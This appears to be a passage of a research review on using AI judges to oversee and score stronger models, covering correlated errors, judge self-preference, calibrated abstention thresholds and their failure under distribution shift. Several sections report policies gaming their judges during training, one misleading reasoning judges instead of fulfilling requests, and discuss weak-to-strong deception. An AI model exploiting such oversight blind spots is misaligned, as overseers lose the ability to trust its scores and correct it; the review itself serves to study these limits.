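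Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where a few tempting wrong options can attract many models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The faulty answer keys described earlier can also inflate such figures. But models also make similar errors in forecasting, where there are no options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

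### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects judging. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

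Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The average correlation was 0.84, partly because more accurate models, which deserve higher marks, also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% to 41%) when both chose from given options.

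The experiment doesn't establish why this happens. A judge may favour a similar model because both make the same mistakes, or because the model's style of explanation makes the judge more likely to accept its answers. Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Kim and colleagues removed the influence of style by using one model's answers as the answer key and marking the other models against them. Such a judge is like the one in the table above, except that it cannot abstain. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the judge, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. In the last column of the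 table, such a judge would count 66 correct answers from the stronger model, which gave 82.

Neither study recorded the judges' confidence. They show that judges accept shared errors, but not how confidently.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions?

Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies overlooked this. It reanalyses the same kind of leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues' study, which Garg co-wrote.

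Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item is one option of one question, so the method can also account for wrong options that many models choose. After this adjustment, most of the apparent excess similarity between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

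But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI models, it attributed nearly all their shared errors to difficult questions, and the models seemed unrelated. When they added more varied models, the OpenAI models looked similar again. If all the available models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't show whether the models share errors because the questions are hard or because the models are alike.

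If a tempting option misleads both the model and the judge, the judge accepts the error even if the two models have nothing else in common. The cause of a shared error doesn't change the damage to oversight, but it does affect the remedy. A judge from another developer might help if models err alike because of how developers train them, but it will help little if some questions mislead every model of similar ability.

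In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges, including current models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same developer.

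Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation on these pairs, which went from 0.465 to 0.467 across the six models. This seems to answer Jo and colleagues, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often five smaller open models failed. Those models' errors correlated only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, so their failure rate may be a poor guide to which pairs are hard for the leading models.

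That low correlation might suggest that a weaker judge is safer because its mistakes are different. But a weaker judge also makes more mistakes, and some will coincide by chance. If two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The leading models were wrong on 11% of the pairs on average, and the smaller models on 34%. At these rates, a second leading model from another developer (ρ = 0.42) would repeat about 48% of a leading model's errors, and a smaller model would repeat about 43%. Although the smaller model's errors are almost unrelated to the leading model's, it would miss nearly as many of the leading model's errors as the second leading model would. All these models were comparing responses, so treating one as the judged model is only an analogy.

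### Training on the judge's scores

When a developer trains a policy on the judge's scores, the policy changes to suit the judge. In the four-case model, the policy gets a reward for matching the judge's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and nothing for a correct answer that the judge can't reproduce. On questions beyond the judge's ability, training therefore pushes the policy away from correct answers and towards the judge's mistakes.

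If this continued until the policy always gave the judge's answer, the stronger model in the table would fall from 82 correct answers to 60. The abstention rate would fall from 34% to zero, so an overseer would see the judge become completely confident while the model got worse.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies on the small judges' scores, using the large model as the standard of quality. When the small judges scored outputs without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the large model fell. A larger training judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

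The way Liu and colleagues calculated the reward suggests that the judges also became very confident. They multiplied each possible score by the probability that the judge gave it and added the results:

reward = Σ x × P(x), for x from 0 to 9.

A judge that is evenly split between 5 and 9 gives a reward of 7. The reward can approach 9 only if the judge puts almost all its probability on 9, so a policy trained on this reward scores higher by making the judge more certain of the 9. Liu and colleagues didn't report an abstention rate, but a confidence threshold based on these probabilities would have escalated almost nothing by the end of training.

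Testing the judge beforehand gave little warning. On existing outputs, the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, had an agreement score with the large model of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The policy then learned to produce outputs unlike those in the test.

Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained on their scores also scored well with the large model, but when Liu and colleagues read one policy's outputs, they found that it was misleading the judges instead of fulfilling the requests. Its outputs also scored highly on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, although the policy had never trained on GPT-4.1's scores. Even a stronger judge from another developer can therefore share the weakness a policy has learned to exploit.

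### Rising scores and falling agreement

*AdaptEvo* (2026) reports a similar pattern in content moderation, where a policy decides whether a social media post breaks a platform's rules and explains its decision. A judge gives a process reward from 0 to 1 for how well the policy gathered evidence and applied the rules. A separate outcome reward measures whether the decision agrees with a human reviewer's. The table compares the average rewards in the first 12 and last 12 of 60 training steps.

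| Judge giving the process reward | Process reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.936 → 0.981 | 0.569 → 0.455 |
| Kimi-K3, simplified instructions | 0.914 → 0.975 | 0.615 → 0.464 |
| Kimi-K3, other run | 0.635 → 0.813 | 0.652 → 0.731 |

In the first two runs, the judge's scores rose towards the maximum while agreement with human decisions fell. In the third, both improved. Kimi-K3 was the judge both in a run where agreement fell and in the run where it improved, so the choice of judge alone doesn't explain the difference.

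The AllSpark team, which did the work, considers the first two runs consistent with a policy exploiting its judge, but not proof of it. The runs started from different policies and used different scoring instructions, so the results can't isolate a cause. The human decisions are also an imperfect standard. The reviewers disagreed on 20.9% of the training cases, and the outcome reward measures agreement with only one of them.

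Agreement may have fallen in two of the runs because the judge's scores started so high that it had little room to reward real improvement. Its initial average was above 0.9 in both, although the average outcome reward was only about 0.6. In the run that went well, the judge's initial average was 0.635. Three runs are too few to test this idea, and a high average doesn't by itself prove that a judge is too lenient.

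These process rewards are scores, not confidence levels, so the runs don't show directly how an abstention rate would have changed. But a system that escalated low-scoring outputs would have escalated fewer in all three runs, including the two where agreement fell.

### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Before AI judges became a common source of rewards, developers mostly used reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each output a single score. In 2023, researchers tried to stop policies from exploiting these models by using several together as an ensemble. The system treated disagreement among the members as a sign that an output's score was unreliable, much as an abstaining judge treats low confidence.

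*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two ways of combining scores from several reward models. One used the lowest score, and the other reduced the average score when the models disagreed. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement. When the system generated many outputs and kept the one with the highest combined score, its choices did not get worse as the number of candidates grew under either method. When the combined scores were used to train a policy, both methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

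An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share. Write member i's score for an output as

rᵢ = q + b + eᵢ,

where q is the output's true quality, b is an error that all the members make, and eᵢ is member i's own error. Averaging many members makes the individual errors largely cancel out, but leaves b unchanged. The difference between one member's score and the average is

rᵢ − r̄ = eᵢ − ē,

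which contains no trace of b. However large the shared error is, it doesn't increase disagreement.

Suppose a good output has a true quality of 6, and three reward models score it 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. A worse output has a true quality of 4, but all three models overrate it by about 3 points, scoring it 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1. The worse output has the higher average, the higher minimum and the smaller disagreement. Every rule just described would select it, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to produce more outputs like it.

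Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they worked best when their members differed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and not just in their final training. But policies still exploited even the more varied ensembles, because all the members had similar patterns of error.

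*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computing power because the members share most of one network, or because developers average several reward models' parameters into one. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members that share more of the network also share more errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors are unbiased, the quality of a policy trained on an ensemble of n members approaches the best achievable level at a rate of 1/√n. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that the members share.

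*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a test closer to escalation. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which cases people should label next. These labels were no more useful for training than labels for randomly chosen cases. Choosing useful training cases isn't the same as catching errors, but the result is another sign that disagreement can be a poor guide to where a model needs correction.

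The same limit applies to panels of AI judges. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their three leading judges, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

### Misbehaviour where the supervisor lacks knowledge

Errors may also concentrate where the supervisor can't correct them. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to prefer harmless responses, using labels from weaker models, while a second training goal conflicted with the first. They then examined cases where the strong model failed to choose the harmless response but would have chosen it without the second goal. In their first set of experiments, about 20% to more than 50% of these failures occurred where the strong model could identify the right answer and its supervisor could not. The share grew with the gap in ability between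 the two models.

Yang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong deception, but the experiments measure where failures occur, not whether a model intends to deceive. Part of the increase occurs because a stronger model knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, although the share of failures grew faster than this knowledge gap. Most of the models were small and are now old, and the result depends on the conflicting goal.

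A confidence threshold might catch some of these failures. Yang and colleagues counted the supervisor as lacking knowledge whenever it gave the harmless response a probability below 0.75. Their published scores therefore combine cases where the supervisor was unsure, which an abstaining judge would escalate, with cases where it confidently preferred the harmful response, which an abstaining judge would not escalate.

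## Do guarantees calibrated on older models hold for a stronger one?

Developers can have people label a few hundred cases, measure how often the judge is wrong above each confidence threshold, and choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit, so they don't have to trust the judge's raw confidence. Jung and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the threshold chosen by their version of this procedure also keeps errors below the limit on new cases. But the proof assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, which may not be true when the judged model is stronger.

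### From labelled cases to a guarantee

The user first picks two numbers. The limit α is the largest acceptable share of verdicts that disagree with people, counting only the cases where the judge gives a verdict. The error level δ is the acceptable chance that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks this limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold λ then satisfies

P(verdict agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

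For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the labelled cases with confidence at or above it, n, and the disagreements among them, k. The observed rate k/n may be low by luck, so the procedure uses an upper bound instead. This is the largest rate R for which

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n independent cases that each have probability R of a disagreement. With δ = 0.1, the bound is the highest true rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements at least 10% of the time. If k is 0, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), so even a perfect record must cover at least 15 cases to support a limit of 15%, and at least 45 to support a limit of 5%.

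The procedure then tests the thresholds in order, from the strictest (for example, 0.999) to the loosest. It stops at the first one whose bound exceeds α and keeps the last one that passed. The table shows an invented example with 500 labelled cases, α = 15% and δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Cases kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 8 | 7% | 11% | Pass |
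| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 13% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 34 | 11% | 14% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 350 | 49 | 14% | 17% | Stop |

The judge would use a threshold of 0.85 and give verdicts on about 60% of cases. At 0.80 the observed rate is still within the limit, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 15%.

The fixed order matters because a developer who tried many thresholds and kept the best might pick a bad one that passed by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can go wrong only if the first threshold that truly breaks the limit passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

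### A cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues extend the method to a cascade, which starts with a cheap judge and passes a case to a stronger one when the first judge's confidence is too low and it abstains. They calibrate the first judge on all the labelled cases, and each later judge only on the cases where every earlier judge abstained. With three judges, each one gets an error level of δ/3, so the chance that any judge's disagreement rate exceeds the limit is at most δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if all of theirs do.

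They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used 500 labelled cases, set δ to 0.1 and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for a target of 85% agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% |
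| GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold based on the observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with thresholds based on the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost never reached the target. A threshold based on the observed rate reached it about half the time, as expected, since that method makes no allowance for chance variation. The cascade reached it in 91.0% of runs, in line with the promised 90%. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts.

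### Where the proof needs matching cases

The proof treats k as a binomial count with a rate equal to the judge's true disagreement rate on later cases. This is correct if the labelled and later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If the labelled cases contain older models' answers and the later ones contain a stronger model's, the bound applies only to the older models' answers. Labelling more of those answers would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it apply to the stronger model.

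The limit could still hold for the stronger model, because it only requires the disagreement rate above the threshold to stay below α. Many changes in the answers would not affect that rate, but the proof does not guarantee that the rate will stay below α after a particular change.

Developers often have labels only for known models but must judge unknown ones, so Jung and colleagues randomly divided the Chatbot Arena data into two sets with no judged models in common, then calibrated on one and tested on the other. Across 1,000 random splits, at least 90% of runs met the target for every agreement target from 70% to 90%. At the 85% target, 91.0% of runs succeeded and coverage was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the original test.

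This is good evidence that the thresholds work for models that weren't used to calibrate them. But a random split puts strong and weak models on both sides, and the test models are as likely to be weaker than the calibration models as stronger. A large gap in ability would be rare, and the average success rate could stay high even if the guarantee failed in the few splits that had one. GPT-4, the cascade's best judge, was also a leading model at the time, so few of the judged models can have been much stronger.

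A better test would calibrate on the weaker half of the models and evaluate on the stronger half. It would also need labels more reliable than users' votes, because if a user and the judge both miss a subtle mistake and choose the answer containing it, that counts as agreement.

### The same agreement with fewer errors caught

Even a guarantee that holds for the stronger model may not cover what an overseer cares about. In the earlier example based on Zhou and colleagues' measurements, the judge agreed with the correct labels about 79% of the time for both models, even though its error detection rate, D, fell from 0.68 for the weaker model to 0.17 for the stronger one. The example used invented values for the share of correct answers, b, which rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and the acceptance rate for correct outputs, A, which rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

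If the judge gives a verdict on every answer, a guarantee of at least 75% agreement holds for both models, but for the stronger one, even a judge that accepted every answer would meet it. An agreement guarantee becomes easier to meet as the judged model improves, and once b exceeds the target, the judge can meet it without detecting any errors.

The guarantee could also fail without any further change in the judge. If people gave the stronger model harder questions and it answered only 60% correctly, agreement would fall to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.638, with the judge still accepting 95% of correct answers and detecting 17% of errors. The acceptance rate would probably fall too, since judges tend to reject more correct answers when questions are harder.

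An overseer who needs the judge to catch errors could set a limit on the share of wrong answers the judge confidently accepts. The binomial method would work the same way, with n counting only labelled answers that are wrong. But this guarantee would depend directly on the error detection rate, so a change like the one above would break it.

### What recalibration reveals

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar guarantee to judges that mark factual answers right or wrong without a reference answer. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If the probabilities of its verdict show too much uncertainty, it searches the web and judges again. It abstains if it is still too uncertain under a second threshold.

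They tested four judges on answers from two models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For each model, they used half the questions to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination of judge, model and dataset, but coverage often differed sharply between the two models. The table shows coverage for an error limit of 20% on the two hardest datasets.

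| Judge | Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14% | 32% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 47% | 74% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 51% | 86% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 32% | 85% | 27% |

Three of the four judges abstained far more often on the stronger model's answers, as an overseer would hope. But the procedure had correct labels for those answers and could use them to set stricter thresholds. The coverage figures reflect both any change in the thresholds and any change in the judges' confidence, so they don't show that abstentions would have risen at the old thresholds. The weakest judge abstained less on the stronger model's answers, perhaps because an error limit is easier to meet when more of the answers are correct.

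A developer could separate the two effects by taking the thresholds set on Qwen3-8B's answers and applying them to Llama-3.1-70B's answers. If the error rate then exceeded 20% while coverage stayed high, the old guarantee would have failed without the abstention rate showing it. The models also come from different developers, so some of the difference in coverage may be unrelated to ability.

Badshah and colleagues' guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, and changing the judged model can break this assumption. The proof also covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs of thresholds for the pair with the highest coverage. A stricter variant of the method corrects for this search.

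Changes in web search results turned out to be harmless. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the datasets about three months later, more than half of the pages had changed by their measure of overlap. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed below every limit they tested, and coverage changed by at most six points. The new pages were apparently about as useful, so the judge's uncertainty was still linked to its errors. A stronger model is more likely to weaken that link, because its errors may be harder to detect and yet leave the judge just as certain.

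### How often certified thresholds fail on new tasks

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how certified thresholds perform on unfamiliar cases. The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, as decision models that, like JEV, choose from a fixed list of options. They set the thresholds by the same kind of ordered testing as Jung and colleagues, then changed the task, the mix of right answers or the list of options.

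Their guarantee applies separately to each known type of input, and only if the labelled and new cases of that type are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. They state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen changes, so they instead counted how often the error rate exceeded a 10% limit. The table shows the results for 27 tests, which combined nine changed settings with three training runs.

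| Confidence score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one threshold from pooled data | 15 | 5 |
| Learned score, one threshold from pooled data | 5 | 3 |
| Full system, with a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs | 4 | 6 |
| Same score as the full system, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 2 |

The learned score combines several signs of uncertainty, including the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. It reduced the failures but didn't remove them. Using the stricter threshold everywhere worked best, though it reduced coverage. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirming.

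The worst failures came from confident errors. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, Qwen3-4B answered about two thirds of cases and got 16% of those wrong. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in all 50 simulated streams. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm still left 84% of streams over the limit.

A change in how often each answer was the correct one was harder to detect. Monitors of confidence, and of how unfamiliar the inputs looked, detected it in at most 1% of streams. When the change was complete, a test comparing the mix of the model's predicted answers with the usual mix detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one.

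Replacing a judged model with a better one also makes "correct" the right verdict more often. In the example above, the share of answers that the judge accepts would rise from 61% to 93%, so a test for changes in the mix of verdicts would probably raise an alarm. But the share would have risen to 82% even if the error detection rate had stayed at 0.68, so the alarm alone wouldn't show whether the judge was missing more errors.

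These experiments changed the task rather than the strength of the judged model, so the failure counts don't predict what would happen with a much stronger model. They do show that a certified threshold can fail badly outside the conditions under which developers set it. A stronger model breaks the exchangeability assumption if its answers fit no known type, or if the system mistakes them for a familiar one.

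### Correcting a new model's score with old error rates

Developers also use labelled cases to correct the judge's overall score for a model, without abstaining on anything. If the judge accepts a share a of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is

b = (a + D − 1) / (A + D − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, first developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare it with other corrections when the labelled and new answers differ. They show that it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's acceptance and error detection rates do not, which is the label shift assumption described earlier. The alternatives they examine also need the share of correct answers to stay the same.

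A capability jump can change all three quantities. The table applies the corrections to a new model that answers 80% of questions correctly, using labels from an old model that answers 50% correctly. In the third column, the judge keeps its old rates of A = 0.90 and D = 0.68. In the last column, the rates change to A = 0.95 and D = 0.17, as in the agreement example. An accurate estimate would be 80% in both columns.

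| Estimate of the new model's accuracy | What must stay the same | Old rates still hold | Rates have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge accepts | Nothing, but the judge's mistakes must cancel out | 78% | 93% |
| Share accepted, minus the judge's average excess on the old model | The average excess | 67% | 82% |
| Old chance that an accepted or rejected answer is correct, applied to the new verdicts | Both chances | 61% | 69% |
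| Rogan–Gladen correction | Acceptance and error detection rates | 80% | 104% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is exact when the old rates hold, but gives an impossible answer when they don't. The second method comes close in the last column only because the judge's excess (the share it accepts minus the true share) happens to be similar for the two models, at 11 and 12.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on real Chatbot Arena data, where it reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models they examined. They calibrated it for each model with labelled comparisons involving that model, so this test doesn't show whether labels collected for one model work for another.

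Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines exactly that kind of reuse. If a developer corrects a new model's score with an old model's rates, the estimate will be wrong by about

[b × ΔA − (1 − b) × ΔD] / J,

where b is the new model's accuracy, ΔA and ΔD are the changes in the judge's two rates, and J = A + D − 1 uses the old rates. A perfect judge has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. Dividing by J enlarges any mismatch in the rates, so reuse is riskiest with a poor judge. In the example above, the error is (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.51) / 0.58, or about 24 points.

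Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the existing model, which had labelled answers, and Gemma 3 12B served as the new model, which did not. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen on biology questions, in percentage points.

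| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with labels for both models | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts ranked the models in the wrong order, and correcting them with Qwen's rates made the mistake much larger. The 95% confidence intervals for those corrected estimates lay entirely below zero, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect the ranking. The mistake arose mainly because both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers but at least 97% of Qwen's. The last row uses a different correction, which compares the verdicts on each model's answers with labels for that model's own answers. It ranks the models correctly but overstates the lead.

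The two models were close in overall accuracy, so a judge's rates can differ greatly between models even without a large gain in capability. The rates also changed differently than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Both judges accepted fewer of the slightly better model's correct answers, so developers can't assume they know which way the rates will change and adjust for it.

Fiedler suggests checking whether J differs between models before reusing the rates, but passing this check doesn't make reuse safe. On maths questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet reusing Qwen's rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the models were almost equal. The check also requires labelled answers from the new model.

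### Repairing confidence without new labels

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that old labels and the new model's unlabelled answers can't guarantee calibrated confidence without further assumptions. In the proof, all the new cases look the same to the judge. The developer would see the same data whether 25% or 75% of them were correct, and so must choose the same confidence either way. That confidence is wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two situations. The result is close to Garg and colleagues' earlier proof about estimating accuracy, but it concerns the confidence scores themselves.

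We also can't tell from the change in accuracy alone whether a judge's scores are still calibrated. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. On a new task, the same scores might still be right, or the low-scoring answers might be correct 75% of the time and the high-scoring ones 25%. Accuracy stays at 50% in both cases, but in the second case every score is off by 50 percentage points.

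Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections to judges' confidence scores carry over between eight kinds of task, including maths, coding and summarising. Thirteen judges scored answers from one or both of two small models. For the eight main judges, a common correction with two adjustable parameters made the confidence scores worse on the new task in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling using 16 labelled examples from the new task made them worse in only 9%.

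They also derived a formal test that uses labelled cases from both tasks to prove that a repair has failed. In simulations, it gave no false alarms, but it detected only 13% of harmful failures with 1,024 labelled cases per task, and none with 256 or fewer. Passing the test doesn't show that a repair works, so a developer who relied on the test could keep using a broken one.

Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones is another possible remedy. If p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of case x among the old and new cases, each old case gets the weight

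w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Averages over the weighted old cases then match averages over the new ones if the covariate shift assumption described earlier holds. When Afrin and Shihab constructed data that met this assumption, reweighting reduced the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, where lower is better. Between real tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without reweighting. A classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly, so there was hardly any overlap for reweighting to use.

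When only the judged model changes, the questions stay the same. Weights based on the questions, like those in Afrin and Shihab's experiment, would then all equal 1 and correct nothing, so the weights would have to depend on the answers. But if the stronger model makes plausible mistakes that the older models never made, no weighting of the old answers can show how the judge handles those mistakes.

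## What detects an outgrown judge more reliably than abstention?

The most direct test is to label some of the new model's outputs and count how many of its errors the judge confidently accepts. The abstention rate reflects only the judge's own uncertainty, so a more reliable check needs outside information, such as labels, another judge's verdicts or a critic's objections. The table compares the main options.

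| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | Cases the judge doubts | Confident errors | Almost nothing |
| Labelled sample of confident verdicts | Confident errors on current work | Errors that the labellers also miss | A few hundred labels for each new model |
| Known errors by the new model | A fall in the error detection rate | Problems on work without known answers | Many labels if the model rarely fails |
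| Stored failures by older models | Loss of an ability the judge used to have | New kinds of error | Little, once collected |
| Disagreement between judges | Errors the judges don't share | Errors they do share | Extra judges |
| Critique or debate | Errors a critic can point out | Errors the critic misses or the judge doesn't check | Extra model calls |

No published study appears to have tested all of these methods on one judge while the judged model improved, so the comparison draws on separate experiments and some arithmetic.

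### Labelling both accepted and rejected outputs

If experts label a random sample of 200 confident verdicts and find 30 wrong, the judge's error rate on such verdicts is about 15%, give or take five points.

Labelling only the accepted outputs can make a judge look more reliable when it has become less so. In the earlier agreement example, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was 26% for the weaker model and 18% for the stronger one, even though the judge's error detection rate fell from 68% to 17%. The decline is visible in the rejected answers, about 87% of which were wrong for the weaker model, compared with 46% for the stronger one.

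An overseer can combine the two samples. Let v be the share of outputs that the judge rejects, u the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, and e the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The error detection rate is then

D = vu / (vu + (1 − v)e).

For the stronger model, v is 0.074, u is 0.46 and e is 0.18, which gives 17%.

Sampling accepted and rejected outputs separately also reduces the number of labels needed. In this example, labeling 200 accepted and 100 rejected outputs gives a margin of error on D of about five points. A simple random sample of 300 outputs would contain only about 60 errors and give a margin of nearly ten points. Reducing that margin to about five points would take about 1,000 labels. With separate sampling, the judge would have to assess about 1,350 outputs to produce 100 rejections, but people would label only 300 of them.

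If the judge abstains, the overseer should also label some of the withheld cases, to measure how accurate its leanings are there.

### Testing the judge on the new model's errors

For tasks with known answers, such as maths problems or programs with tests, a developer can collect the new model's wrong answers and count how many the judge rejects. A large fall in error detection shows up in a small sample. A model that fails 20% of the time produces 30 errors in about 150 answers. If the judge rejected 5 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval for its error detection rate would run from about 6% to 35%, far below the 68% it achieved on the weaker model.

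Smaller changes take much more data to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 58% needs about 360 errors from each model, or about 1,800 answers from a model that fails 20% of the time. A very reliable model may not produce enough errors to study, as Canale and Soulis found with their strongest agent.

Errors from other sources are a poor substitute, because *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* found that errors from one source can be much harder for judges than errors from another. The old and new models should also answer the same questions.

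A test should separately measure how often a judge accepts correct outputs, because a judge can also fail by rejecting them. Both judges in Fiedler's study rejected correct biology answers from one model, which a test made up entirely of errors would have missed.

All these measurements come from work that someone can check, so an overseer who relies on them for work that no one can check has to assume that the judge performs similarly there.

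### How many labels a judge can save

Developers hope to cut labelling costs by having the judge assess most outputs and using a small labelled sample to correct its score. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much this can save when estimating the share of a model's outputs that are correct.

The standard method averages the judge's verdicts over a large unlabelled sample, then adds the average difference between the true labels and the verdicts on the labelled sample. An adjustable weight reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are uninformative. The resulting estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average however biased the judge is.

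Let ρ be the correlation between the true label (1 if the output is correct, 0 if not) and the judge's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject). Even with unlimited free verdicts, the judge can make each label worth at most

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If ρ² is 0.5, for example, 100 labels and the judge's verdicts are worth at most 200 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it uses only the labels and accept-or-reject verdicts from a uniform random sample.

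The paper then shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is right, so no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A judge that a model has outgrown will often meet this condition.

The actual saving can be much smaller. In the notation used earlier, with a as the share of answers the judge accepts,

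ρ² = b(1 − b)(A + D − 1)² / [a(1 − a)].

The table applies this to the agreement example.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the true labels | 79% | 79% |
| ρ² | 0.354 | 0.034 |
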